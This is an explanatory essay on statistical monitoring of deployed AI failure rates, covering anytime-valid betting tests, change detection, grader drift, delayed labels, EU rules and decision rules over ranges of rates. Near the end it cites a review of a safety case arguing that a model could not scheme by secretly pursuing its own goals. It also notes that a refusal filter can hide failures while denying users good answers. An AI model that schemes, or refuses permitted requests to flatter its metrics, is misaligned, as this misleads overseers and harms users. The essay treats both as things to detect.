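A confidence sequence is a series of intervals, one after each trial, with a 95% probability that every interval contains its target. *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences* (Howard, Ramdas and colleagues, 2018) constructs sequences of intervals whose widths shrink to zero. An evaluator can build a confidence sequence by running a separate betting test against every candidate value of the rate and dropping a value when the capital of the bettor who opposes it reaches 20. By Ville's inequality, the chance of ever dropping the true value is at most 5%.

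When the rate moves, the target moves too. Let $p_i$ be the chance of failure on trial $i$, given everything that happened before it. The sequence then covers the average of the current rates so far,

$$\mu_n = \frac{p_1 + \dots + p_n}{n}.$$

*Closed-form empirical Bernstein confidence sequences for scalars and matrices* (2025) makes no assumption about how this average behaves, so the average can keep changing forever. *Time-uniform central limit theory and asymptotic confidence sequences* (2021) estimates the same average using a large-sample approximation.

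Henzinger, Kueffner and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment Monitoring*, use an explicit formula. For outcomes between 0 and 1, the margin after $n$ trials is

$$\frac{\sqrt{2.13\,V g + 1.76\,g^2} + 1.33\,g}{n}, \qquad g = 2\ln\!\left(\frac{\pi \ln V}{\sqrt 6}\right) + \ln\frac{2}{0.05},$$

where $V$ is the sum of squared differences between each outcome and the average before it. At the end of the earlier twelve-month record, $V$ is about 1,350 and the margin is 0.14 percentage points. The interval runs from 1.00% to 1.28%, compared with 1.08% to 1.20% for an ordinary interval. The extra width is the price of being able to look every day.

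Both intervals describe the average over the whole year, which responds to a change as slowly as the running frequency does. After 100,000 interactions at 0.9%, it takes another 100,000 at 1.5% to raise the average to 1.2%. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) tests whether the average so far exceeds a nominal level. This test is suitable for tracking total harm since release, but not for catching a recent change.

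Henzinger and colleagues apply their formula to models that engineers use to prove a system safe. They use "alignment" to mean that such a model predicts the system's next state well, not that an AI has good values. Their monitor scores each prediction and reports a confidence sequence for the average expected score. A second version compares two models. They tested the monitor on eight standard Markov chains, giving it models with deliberately wrong probabilities. With inverted probabilities, it needed an average of 29 to 78 steps to find the model worse than a reference model. With milder errors, it usually needed 63 to 562 steps, and in 4 of 32 comparisons it reached no decision within 1,000. The simulated systems never changed, so these tests do not show how soon the monitor would detect drift.

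### An alarm for a failure rate above 1.2%

A betting test can check the failure rate at each trial rather than the average rate over many trials. Suppose the hypothesis is that the rate never exceeds 1.2%, and a bettor suspects it is 1.5%. The bettor's capital is multiplied by 0.015/0.012 = 1.25 after each failure and by 0.985/0.988, or about 0.997, after each success. The bet is fair when the rate is 1.2% and loses money on average when the rate is lower. If the rate stays at or below 1.2%, the chance that the capital ever reaches 20 times its starting value is therefore at most 5%, however the rate varies.

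The hypothesis allows the chance of failure to vary in any order between 0 and 1.2%, so it is a chaotic probability model. *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (2026) treats models of this general kind and requires the chance of ever raising a false alarm to stay below a chosen limit under every process the model allows. The hypothesis also does not restrict what users ask for, so requests can change freely as long as failures stay rare. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021) argued for this design because many changes in the data are harmless and need no response.

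At a failure rate of 1.5%, the logarithm of the capital grows by an average of

$$0.015\ln 1.25 + 0.985\ln\frac{0.985}{0.988} \approx 0.00035$$

per interaction. The capital needs about 8,500 interactions to reach 20, which is just under four weeks at 10,000 a month.

Suppose the system first handles 10,000 interactions with a failure rate of 0.9%. The logarithm of the bettor's capital falls by about 0.001 per interaction, so the capital drops to about 1/23,000 of its starting value. If the rate then jumps to 1.5%, the bettor has to win all of this back, and the alarm takes about 37,000 more interactions. The delay grows with the number of good interactions before the jump, and a million of them would delay the alarm by almost 2.9 million interactions.

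The twelve-month record shows the same effect. During the first three months, the bettor's capital falls to less than one ten-billionth of its starting value. The high rates in months 5 and 6 multiply it by about 190, which is not nearly enough to recover the loss.

The bettor can also miss a small excess. At a suspected rate of 1.5%, the bets make money only when the true rate is above 1.34%, so a steady rate of 1.3% would violate the hypothesis without making the bettor any money. Dividing the capital among bettors who suspect different rates solves this, but detection is still slow. Even a bettor who correctly suspects 1.3% needs about 73,000 interactions.

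### Restarted tests

One remedy for lost capital is to start a new test at every interaction, each with a capital of 1, and add up the capital of all of them. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, developed this method for a wide range of data. The evaluator does not have to store the separate tests, because the total $M_n$ follows a simple rule:

$$M_n = L_n\,(M_{n-1} + 1), \qquad M_0 = 0,$$

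where $L_n$ is 1.25 after a failure and 0.997 after a success. Good periods wipe out the old tests, but new ones keep replacing them.

The 5% guarantee no longer holds for the total, because the test restarts endlessly and each restart is another opportunity for a false alarm. Shin and colleagues instead guarantee a long average time to a false alarm. While the hypothesis is true, each test has an expected capital of at most 1. If the alarm comes at trial $N$, the expected total then is therefore at most the expected value of $N$. The total has reached the threshold $A$ by that trial, so the average time to a false alarm is at least $A$.

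A threshold of 20, which gave the single test a 5% error rate for all time, guarantees an average of only 20 interactions before a false alarm here. To guarantee an average of at least a year at 10,000 interactions a month, the evaluator needs a threshold of 120,000. *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (2026) adds that, with a threshold of $A$, the chance of a false alarm within the first $m$ trials is at most $m/A$, or about 8% in the first month.

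The high threshold delays the alarm less than one might expect, because thousands of tests contribute to the total. The table shows approximately how many interactions pass, on average, between a jump from 0.9% to 1.5% and the alarm.

| Good interactions before the jump | Single test, threshold 20 | Restarted tests, threshold 120,000 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8,500 | 9,500 |
| 10,000 | 37,000 | 9,000 |
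| 1,000,000 | 2,900,000 | 9,000 |

Raising the guaranteed average to ten years increases the delay to only about 15,000 interactions. If failures were spread evenly within each month of the twelve-month record, the restarted tests with the one-year threshold would have raised an alarm about three weeks into month 5.

An older method, CUSUM, uses the largest capital among the restarted tests instead of the sum. With the same threshold, it would take about 30,000 interactions. CUSUM can use a much lower threshold if the evaluator knows exactly how the system behaves before a change, but Shin and colleagues recommend the sum when that behaviour is irregular. Their example is the Cleveland Cavaliers, a basketball team whose results varied widely between seasons. With an average time to false alarm of at least 1,000 games, their method detected an improvement during the 2014–15 season, after LeBron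 James returned to the team.

An evaluator who needs to limit the chance of ever raising a false alarm can give later tests less starting capital, so that the capital across all tests adds up to at most 1. The threshold can then stay at 20, but the delay grows slowly with the length of the good period. If the test that starts at trial $s$ receives $1/(s(s+1))$, the delay after a million good interactions is roughly 60,000 interactions. This version makes sense when an alarm would lead to something drastic, such as withdrawing a product. A guarantee on the average time between false alarms is more useful for a team that investigates each alarm and then carries on.

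### Alarms that survive a change of model

Developers replace models every few months, and a limit that was reasonable for the old model may be wrong for the new one. Dubey and Huo (2026), in *Certified Adaptive Refresh*, designed an alarm that stays valid through such changes. Their system answers each question with a list of possible answers, and a miss is a list that leaves out the correct one. The operator follows three rules:

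1. Choose the new version first, and only then collect fresh labelled questions to measure it. The measurement gives an allowance, which is an upper bound on the version's miss rate.
2. Limit the total chance that any allowance is too low, for example to 2.5% over the whole deployment, and count every attempt at a measurement, including discarded ones.
3. Fix the version, the allowance and the bet before each question arrives.

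A single bettor then bets against whichever allowance is in force and carries its capital over when the version changes. If the alarm sounds when the capital reaches 40, the total chance of a false alarm is at most 2.5% + 2.5% = 5%, however many updates there are. Without the second rule, an operator who allowed each of 100 independent measurements a 5% chance of error would have a 99.4% chance of at least one wrong allowance.

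Dubey and Huo tested the alarm on stored answers from the language model Qwen2.5. After 500 questions, the stream switched to a single subject. The alarm sounded within 5,000 questions in all 210 runs where the switch had pushed misses above the allowance, and in none of the 222 runs with a harmless switch or no switch. They also replaced the model with a smaller one. Recalibrating on fresh questions kept the average miss rate at 9.9%, just under the 10% target. When they kept the settings based on the old model's scores, the rate rose to 16.4%.

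The default monitor divides the bettor's capital among bets that start at different times, which avoids what happened to the bettor at 1.2% without ever resetting the capital. In a simulation with an update every 100 questions and a miss rate four points above the allowance, it detected 99.9% of cases. A monitor that restarted at each update, with a share of the permitted error each time, detected at most 4.5%, because no version lasted long enough to provide much evidence.

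The weak point is the size of the allowance. With 100 fresh questions and a 10% target, it can reach 17.5%, so a new model that misses 15% of the time would not trigger an alarm. Labelling more questions per update would lower the allowance.

Silent updates are harder to handle because the operator does not know a new measurement is due. On a second benchmark, the monitor detected 56.6% of harmful unannounced changes. Comparing a digital fingerprint of each component with the approved one worked much better, cutting the share of later questions with an excessive miss rate from 29.8% to 0.4%. A company that rents a model over the internet usually cannot take such a fingerprint, but it can rerun a fixed set of requests every day and test whether the results have changed.

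### Changes in level and changes in ranking

When a deployed system gives each case a risk score, the number of bad outcomes can rise even though the scores still rank the cases correctly. *Which Loans, Not How Many* (Xu, 2026) separates changes in the number of outcomes from changes in how well the scores rank cases, for models that predict which mortgages borrowers will repay early.

Suppose a model gives loan A a 10% chance of early repayment and loan B a 1% chance. The odds are 1 to 9 and 1 to 99, so A's odds are 11 times B's. If exactly one of the two borrowers repays early, the chance that it is A is 11/12, or 92%. If a fall in interest rates triples the odds for every loan, this chance stays the same. But if the scores become less informative, so that A's odds are only $\sqrt{11}$ times B's, it drops to 77%. The exponent on the original odds ratio of 11 is called the slope, and it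 is 1 when rates fall and 1/2 when the scores become less informative. Xu therefore takes the monthly number of early repayments as given and tests only which loans were repaid early. A separate test tracks the overall level.

Xu ran the tests on 1.3 million loans from the US mortgage company Freddie Mac, reserving 2016 to August 2025 for a final check. One model was retrained every January, and the other stayed as it was in 2015. The level test raised an alarm for both in January 2018. A test for a slope below a set tolerance raised no alarm for either. A more sensitive test for any change in the slope signalled a fall for the unchanged model in April 2018 and a rise for the retrained one in August 2019. On this evidence, both models needed an adjustment to their overall level, but their rankings gave no reason to replace either one.

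The sensitive test guarantees an average of only 20 months before a false alarm, which is poor protection over almost ten years. But in simulations with a constant slope on the same loans, it raised a false alarm in only 2% to 4% of runs. Xu also found that chance and the changing mix of loans could explain most of the movement in the usual monthly measure of ranking quality. For the retrained model, simulations with a constant slope reproduced 78% of the measure's variance before 2016 and 70% afterwards, though with wide margins of error.

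### When the true outcome arrives late

All these tests depend on whether each interaction failed, and sometimes that takes months to find out. If outcomes take 60 days to arrive, the alarm that needs 8,500 interactions comes about 86 days after the failure rate rises, instead of 26.

Late outcomes can also bias the count. Suppose customers report failures within a week, but the evaluator records a success only after 60 days without a complaint. On day 30, every recorded outcome is a failure. Dubey and Huo prove that their alarm tolerates late labels for a single version when the delay is unrelated to the outcome, but here the delay depends on the outcome. The evaluator can avoid the bias by waiting until all outcomes from a given day are due and then counting them together.

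Solozobov (2026), in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, examined what can be learned before outcomes are known from substitutes such as shifts in a model's inputs, shifts in its scores and signs of growing uncertainty. Solozobov introduced artificial changes into data on about 590,000 card transactions and hid the outcomes for 30 to 180 days. A combination of substitutes detected every change that affected the inputs, but none that left the inputs looking the same and changed their relation to fraud.

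More unlabelled data would not help with the second kind, because nothing the monitor measures has changed. Careful fraudsters also try to cause this kind. A substitute measure that shows no change is therefore weak evidence that the failure rate is stable. Checking a small random sample by hand, even if it is expensive, gives information that unlabelled data cannot provide.

### When the grader changes

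When outcomes for an AI system are missing, another AI model often grades the answers instead, and a change in that grader can look like a change in the system. Li turns the remedy mentioned earlier, regrading old outputs, into a continuous test. Alongside its normal work, the current grader keeps regrading a fixed set of answers that people have already graded, and a betting test tracks the gap between its grades and the human ones.

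A second test tracks the grades of new answers. If both tests raise an alarm, Li blames the grader unless the first test's alarm comes more than a set number of items after the second's. Li allows this delay because a stricter grader also lowers the grades of new answers, so the second test may react first.

Li tried this on two datasets, with 60 runs of 1,200 items for each condition. In one experiment, a newer Gemini model silently replaced the original grader and gave marks up to 0.07 higher on a scale from 0 to 1. With 200 old answers and one regrading for every five new items, the method detected the new grader in all 60 runs on the first dataset and 50 on the second. With 50 old answers and one regrading for every 20 items, it detected the change in only 4 of 60 runs on each dataset. In another experiment, the same grader received stricter instructions. With a waiting period of 300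 items, the method correctly identified the grader as the cause in 110 of 120 runs on the first dataset and all 120 on the second.

The whole arrangement cost about 64% as much as having the expensive grader mark every item. But on the first dataset it detected only 41 of 60 real declines in the system, all of which affected a single topic. When the system and the grader change together, the arrangement is designed to report only the grader's change, so the team has to regrade recent answers with a grader it trusts before concluding that the system is fine.

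### Fixes that change the rate

Teams often patch a failing system before a test reaches its threshold. Suppose engineers patch a system whenever the bettor's capital reaches 10, and each patch brings the failure rate back down to 0.9%. The capital then falls again and may never reach the threshold of 20, even though the rate has exceeded 1.2% several times. The guarantee against false alarms still holds, because it allows the rate to depend on the past. But the lack of an alarm no longer suggests that the rate stayed low, so the evaluator should record every patch and the capital at the time.

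A fix can also lower the failure rate by refusing requests the system would have failed on. If the system fails on 150 of 10,000 requests, and a new filter refuses 500 of the 10,000, including 75 that would have failed, the failure rate among answered requests drops from 1.5% to 0.79%, but 425 users lose a good answer. A second test on the refusal rate would catch the increase in refusals. The evaluator can allow each test a 2.5% chance of a false alarm to keep the total chance to no more than 5%.

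### What NIST found

The March 2026 study by Rao and colleagues, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), suggests that few organisations are ready to run such tests. It divides monitoring into six areas: whether the system still works as intended, whether its infrastructure is reliable, how people interact with it, security, legal compliance and large-scale effects on society. Human interaction made up a larger share of the workshop participants' discussion than of the research literature, and security made up a smaller share.

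The obstacles to measuring a failure rate were mostly basic. Participants lacked trusted standards, reliable reference answers and agreed baselines for measuring a decline. They had trouble combining logs from different parts of a system, and customers often could not see what an outside supplier's product did with their data. One participant warned that automatic surveys tend to get answers only from unhappy users, which would make a failure rate based on those surveys too high.

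Rao and colleagues list how often to check a deployed system, and who should be responsible for checking it, as open questions. Anytime-valid tests partly answer the first question because checking more often no longer causes more false alarms, so the frequency depends on the resources each check takes. These tests don't help decide who is responsible. Rao and colleagues collected opinions and published remarks, so their study shows which problems experts notice but not how common each one is.

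### Legal duties in the European Union

The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or credit scoring, to monitor them after deployment. Article 72 requires a provider to have a monitoring plan and to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime, in proportion to the risks. Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents to the authorities, generally within 15 days of learning of them and sooner in the most serious cases. The Act does not specify a statistical test or an acceptable rate of false alarms.

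As adopted in 2024, the Act set these duties to begin on 2 August 2026 for most high-risk systems and on 2 August 2027 for those in products that already had their own safety rules, such as medical devices. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules to no later than December 2027 for the first group and August 2028 for the second. Providers should check the current text of the Act for the dates in force. Separate duties for the most capable general-purpose models, including the reporting of serious incidents, have applied since 2 August 2025.

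Solozobov points out that monitoring rules of this kind assume access to outcomes, but in fields such as fraud detection, those outcomes do not yet exist when the provider needs them. The provider can still document how long outcomes take to arrive, which substitute measures it tracks in the meantime, and which changes those measures cannot detect.

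## Deciding on a range of failure rates instead of one

An evaluator who cannot name a single failure rate still has to decide whether to keep a system running. In the twelve-month record, the monthly rate ranged from 0.8% to 1.5%. Suppose the evaluator expects the rate to stay within that range and has three options:

1. Run the system unchecked. Each interaction is worth 1, and each failure costs 60.
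2. Have people check the answers, which costs 0.35 per interaction and halves the failures.
3. Withhold the system, which is worth 0.

At a failure rate of $p$, an interaction is worth $1 - 60p$ on average without checking and $0.65 - 30p$ with checking. The two are equal when $p$ is about 1.17%. Running without checking is best below that rate, checking is best between 1.17% and 2.17%, and withholding is best above 2.17%.

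| Option | Value at 0.8% | Value at 1.14% | Value at 1.5% | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchecked | 0.52 | 0.316 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Checking | 0.41 | 0.308 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| Withholding | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.52 |

At the year's average rate of 1.14%, unchecked running wins narrowly. With the whole range, the answer depends on the decision rule.

The worst-case rule picks the option with the highest value at its own worst rate, which here is checking, at 0.20. As long as the current rate never exceeds 1.5%, checking is worth at least 0.20 per interaction on average, even if the running frequency never settles.

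The regret rule picks the option with the smallest maximum regret. An option's regret at a given rate is the gap between its value and the best value available at that rate. Checking has a maximum regret of 0.52 − 0.41 = 0.11, at a rate of 0.8%, and unchecked running has a maximum regret of 0.20 − 0.10 = 0.10, at a rate of 1.5%, so the rule picks unchecked running.

The economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed a weighted average of an option's worst and best values. With a weight of $w$ on the worst value, unchecked running scores $0.52 - 0.42w$ and checking scores $0.41 - 0.21w$. Unchecked running scores higher if $w$ is below 0.52, so a slight lean toward pessimism is enough to switch the choice to checking.

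The philosopher Isaac Levi's rule, E-admissibility, permits any option that is best for at least one rate in the range. Here it permits either running unchecked or checking, but not withholding.

If reviewers can check a random share of the interactions instead of all or none, checking 48% of them cuts the maximum regret to about 0.05. The worst-case rule would still require checking all of them.

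### Weaknesses of the rules

The worst-case rule can pick an option that is not the best for any probability in the range. *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities* (Troffaes, 2018) gives an example with a coin whose chance of heads is between 28% and 70%. One option pays 2.35 for certain. The others include a bet that pays 4 on heads, one that pays 4 on tails, and one that pays 3 on heads and 2 on tails. The worst-case rule picks the certain payment, because no other option has a worst-case expected gain above 2.28. Yet whatever the chance of heads, at least one of the three bets has an expected gain of 2.40 or more, so E-admissibility rules out the certain payment. The worst-case rule is still defensible here, because E-admissibility does not determine which bet to take, and any of them could turn out worse than 2.35.

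Troffaes also points out that E-admissibility permits fewer options as the range narrows, whereas the worst-case rule usually selects a single option even for someone who knows nothing. If the failure rate could be anything from 0% to 100%, the worst-case rule would require withholding the system, and E-admissibility would permit all three options.

Adding an option that nobody takes can change which option the regret rule selects. Suppose a second team of reviewers becomes available, and using both teams costs 0.65 per interaction and removes 90% of failures. Using both is worth 0.30 at a failure rate of 0.8% and 0.26 at 1.5%. The maximum regret of unchecked running rises from 0.10 to 0.16, because the best value at 1.5% is now 0.26. The maximum regret is still 0.11 for checking with one team, and it is 0.22 for using both. The rule therefore switches from unchecked running to checking with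 one team.

### Elga's two bets

A more general objection is that acting on ranges can mean passing up a sure gain. Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, imagines two bets on a claim, such as "it will rain tomorrow". Bet A loses $10 if the claim is true and wins $15 if it is false. Bet B wins $15 if the claim is true and loses $10 if it is false. Taking both guarantees a gain of $5. Someone learns in advance that they will be offered both bets, one right after the other.

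If this person's probability for rain ranges from 10% to 80%, the expected gain ranges from −$5 to $12.50 for bet A and from −$7.50 to $10 for bet B. E-admissibility applied to each bet separately permits refusing either one, and therefore both. Elga considers refusing both irrational and concludes that perfectly rational people have precise probabilities.

Elga considers several ways to avoid this problem. One could value every bet at the midpoint of the range, but that would set an exact price for every bet on imprecise evidence, and the range was meant to avoid such false precision. One could let each choice narrow the range, but then putting on a raincoat would make someone more confident of rain. One could also refuse bet A while planning to accept bet B, but Elga objects that someone who cares only about money has the same reasons for and against bet B whether or not bet A came first.

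The argument turned out not to work against the worst-case rule. Elga (2012) concedes in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* that a person who follows this rule and thinks ahead will accept both bets. After accepting bet A, the person would also accept bet B, because that guarantees a gain of $5. After refusing bet A, the person would refuse bet B as well and gain nothing, so accepting bet A is better.

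Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, argue that people with imprecise probabilities can make reasonable sequences of decisions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities*, they also defend rules that permit refusing both bets but don't require it. The encyclopedia adds that a shortage of good decision rules would not show that ranges describe beliefs badly. Fröhlich and Williamson suggest that part of the dispute depends on the data. They argue that if outcomes really come from a set of probabilities, a range is the right belief about them. This argument does not help someone who uses a range only because they don't know a fixed rate.

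Elga's problem arises in monitoring too. Suppose the system handles 10,000 interactions a month and turning checking on or off costs 300 each time. Starting to check recovers that cost within a month if the failure rate is above 1.27%, and stopping recovers it if the rate is below 1.07%. Both rates are in the range, so E-admissibility permits a switch every month. An evaluator who alternated monthly for a year would pay for 11 switches. If the rate was constant, six months unchecked followed by six months of checking would have given the same results for 3,000 less, whatever that rate was. The evaluator can avoid this waste by comparing policies for the whole year instead of judging each month alone.

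### When learning widens the range

Another objection to acting on ranges is dilation, in which new information widens a range. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a puzzle by Roger White. Someone takes a claim you know nothing about and writes it on one side of a fair coin and its denial on the other, putting whichever is true on the heads side. Paint hides which side is heads. Before the toss, your probability for heads is 1/2. If the coin lands with the claim showing, it has landed heads exactly if the claim is true, so your probability for heads now runs from 0 to 1, as it does for the claim. The range widens in the same way if the denial is showing.

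One reply is that people with different precise opinions about the claim would all start at 1/2, update correctly and end up disagreeing, and a single person's range can widen for the same reason. But dilation also undermines I. J. Good's theorem that, roughly, free information never makes a decision worse on average.

Suppose a system's overall failure rate is known to be 1.1%. Half the requests come from each of two customer groups, and either group's rate could be anywhere from 0.7% to 1.5%, as long as the two rates average 1.1%. An evaluator who can't tell which group a request comes from runs the system unchecked, for an average value of 0.34 per interaction. If a label shows the group, the range for that request is 0.7% to 1.5%, and the worst-case rule requires checking. This holds for both groups, so the evaluator checks every request, and the average value falls to 0.32. Someone who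 foresaw this would give up as much as 0.02 per interaction to avoid seeing the labels. Elga notes that the worst-case rule sometimes requires giving up value to avoid information.

If only the total matters, choosing a policy before seeing any labels solves the problem. Running unchecked whatever the label is worth exactly 0.34, and no other policy guarantees more. If each group suffers its own failures, the wider range is appropriate, because a low rate in one group does not help the other. In either case, the evaluator should keep the labels and count each group's failures separately, since a few months of data would narrow both ranges.

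### Where the range should come from

The highest and lowest past rates do not bound future rates. Suppose the order of the months carries no information, which is a favourable assumption. The worst month in two years is then equally likely to be any of the 24, so there is a 50% chance that the second year contains a month worse than any in the first. If the rate is drifting upward, the chance is higher.

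Starting from complete ignorance does not work either. If an evaluator wants the probability that an update has made the system worse, and allows every starting probability from 0 to 1, the range will still be 0 to 1 after any number of observations, as long as the data are possible under both hypotheses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this belief inertia. To avoid it, the evaluator needs an assumption that excludes starting probabilities close to 0 and 1.

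One such assumption is a bound on drift. If the current rate is between $L$ and $U$ and can move by at most $b$ a month, then after $t$ months it is between $L - bt$ and $U + bt$. In the last month of the record, the rate was 1.22%, with a 95% interval of about 1.0% to 1.44%. Allowing 0.1 percentage points of drift a month for three months gives a range of about 0.7% to 1.7%. This allowance seems too small, since the rate fell by 0.47 points between months 6 and 7, about three times the difference that chance typically produces between two months. An evaluator can make a bound more credible by controlling what causes drift, for example by fixing the model version and limiting how fast any one customer's traffic can grow.

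Stress tests show what would happen under conditions not in the log. In the earlier example with three types of task, failure rates ran from 0.5% for writing to 3% for coding. If those rates hold, the overall rate will stay within that range for any mix of the three. The range does not cover new tasks or a new model, and it does not show how likely the bad mixes are.

| Source of the range | Range | Worst-case rule | Regret rule | E-admissibility permits |
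|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past monthly extremes | 0.8% to 1.5% | Checking | Unchecked | Unchecked, checking |
| Last month plus three months of drift | 0.7% to 1.7% | Checking | Checking | Unchecked, checking |
| Any mix of known tasks | 0.5% to 3% | Withholding | Checking | All three |

Changing the range alters the decision as much as changing the rule does. An evaluator who reports only "we used the worst case" leaves out the range, which is the more important half of the decision. For a decision about the next few months, a drift bound is the best starting point because its assumption is explicit and later data can contradict it. The stress-test range is more suitable when use could plausibly change suddenly, such as before a launch in a new market.

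### Limits on the average and on every window

A company may also set a maximum failure rate and promise to act when the system exceeds it. Suppose the limit is 1.2%. In the twelve-month record, the running frequency exceeded this limit only once, reaching 1.21% at the end of month 6. The monthly rate exceeded it in five months.

The average failure rate since release changes slowly, so a limit on it allows a long good period to offset a bad one. After a million interactions at 0.9%, the system could fail about 5,000 times in the next 167,000 interactions before the average reached 1.2%. A limit on each month's failure rate prevents this, and a system that meets it every month also meets the limit on the average at the end of each month.

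The monthly limit is more sensitive to chance. With 10,000 interactions a month, a system with a constant failure rate of 1.1% would have an observed rate above 1.2% in about one month in six, and at least once in most years. The limit should therefore apply to the underlying rate, with an anytime-valid alarm used to judge when the evidence of a breach is strong enough.

The choice between limiting the average failure rate and limiting the rate in every period depends on whether good periods can make up for bad ones. If every failure leads to a refund, only the total matters, so a limit on the average is appropriate. A hospital that can correct 150 errors a month but not 300 needs a limit on every month, or even every week.

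### Two levels to prevent constant switching

With a single threshold, chance alone can cause frequent switching. Suppose the evaluator starts checking when the previous month's failure rate was above 1.17% and stops when it was below. If the true rate is exactly 1.17%, each month's rate is about equally likely to fall above or below the threshold, so the evaluator switches about six times a year for no benefit.

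The evaluator can switch less often by using two levels based on the switching cost of 300, starting checks above 1.27% and stopping them only below 1.07%. At a true rate of 1.17%, it then switches about twice a year, but it responds more slowly to real changes. On the twelve-month record, both policies would have switched three times, but the two-level policy would have resumed checking in month 12 instead of month 11. After switching costs, it would have earned 370 more than running unchecked all year, while the single threshold would have earned 1,040 more than running unchecked. Two levels are worth having when the rate stays near the break-even point, and less so when it swings widely, as it did here.

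The evaluator has to measure failures before reviewers correct them. If the system fails 1.5% of the time, the reviewers' corrections reduce the rate users see to 0.75%. If the threshold were based on user complaints, reviewers would stop checking, the rate users see would return to 1.5%, and the checking would start again.

### Release with limited exposure

Before release, the range may be too wide to justify either full use or none. If the range is 0.5% to 3%, an evaluator who strictly follows the worst-case rule will withhold the system. They will also reject a small trial of 2,000 checked interactions, because it would lose 500 if the rate were 3%, while withholding the system loses nothing. They will therefore never collect the data that could show the system to be safe.

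The regret rule gives a better answer here. If the system could handle a million interactions, withholding it has a maximum regret of 700,000, the amount it would have earned unchecked at a failure rate of 0.5%. If the evaluator instead runs the trial, grades all 2,000 interactions and picks the best option for the observed rate, the expected regret is below 20,000 at every rate in the range. This is because a wrong choice is likely only when the rate is near a break-even point, where the options are worth almost the same.

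This calculation assumes that the trial's users resemble later users and that the loss from a failure is 60. Volunteers may ask easier questions than the public, so the evaluator should widen access in stages and estimate a new range at each stage. If a single failure could be catastrophic, even a small trial may be unacceptable, and the worst-case rule's caution is justified.

Withdrawal needs its own threshold. It is better to return to checking or to a smaller share of traffic as soon as the upper end of the range passes 2.17%, and to withdraw the system if the range does not come back down by a set date. Waiting for proof that the rate is above 2.17% would leave a dangerous system running while the evidence accumulated.

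### How long an evaluation stays valid

A drift bound also gives evidence an expiry date. If the rate is at most $U$ today, can rise by at most $b$ a month, and makes an option worse than withholding above $p^*$, the evidence supports that option for

$$t = \frac{p^* - U}{b}$$

months. With $U$ at 1.44% and a drift of 0.1 points a month, the evidence supports checking for about seven months, but unchecked running, which breaks even at 1.67%, for only about two. The same evaluation therefore expires sooner for a riskier use. If the drift is 0.3 points a month, both periods are a third as long.

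*The AI Evaluability Gap* (2026) proposes a similar idea for AI governance in general. It treats confidence in a decision as something that declines without new evidence, and recommends recertifying a system when confidence falls below a required level instead of on fixed dates. A stable classifier might need recertifying after years, and an AI agent in a changing market after weeks. These periods are only illustrative, as is the paper's formula, in which confidence declines exponentially. The paper acknowledges that real declines often come in jumps, so an expiry date should come with a list of events that end validity immediately, such as a model update, a new tool or a new group of users.

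Few published safety documents justify how long their evidence stays valid. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examines Google DeepMind's argument that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own goals. The paper recommends that reviewers ask how long a safety case stays valid and why. In its model card, Google assumes that if a model stays below an alert threshold, models developed before the next regular test will not reach the dangerous level of capability either. The external reviewers object that developers are actively trying to improve some of the abilities that would invalidate the argument, such as a model's awareness of its own situation. They want a safety case to state which observed behaviour would make it invalid.

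Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which covers catastrophic risks, schedules a risk report every three to six months, describing the company's models as of a date no more than 30 days before publication. The information in a report can therefore be about seven months old by the time the next one appears. The policy also requires separate analyses when the company releases a significantly more capable model, and within 30 days of finding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds. These triggers matter more than the schedule because a new model can invalidate old evidence in a day.

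The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI also combines dates with triggers. According to the law firm Kennedys, providers who sign it agree to reassess their safety framework at least every 12 months, or earlier if they have reason to think it is no longer adequate. They also run lighter evaluations at trigger points during a model's life. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, includes such trigger points and safety margins in an example framework. A safety margin serves the same purpose as the gap between $U$ and $p^*$. If a developer publishes the size of its margin and the assumed rate of change, outsiders can calculate the expiry date themselves.
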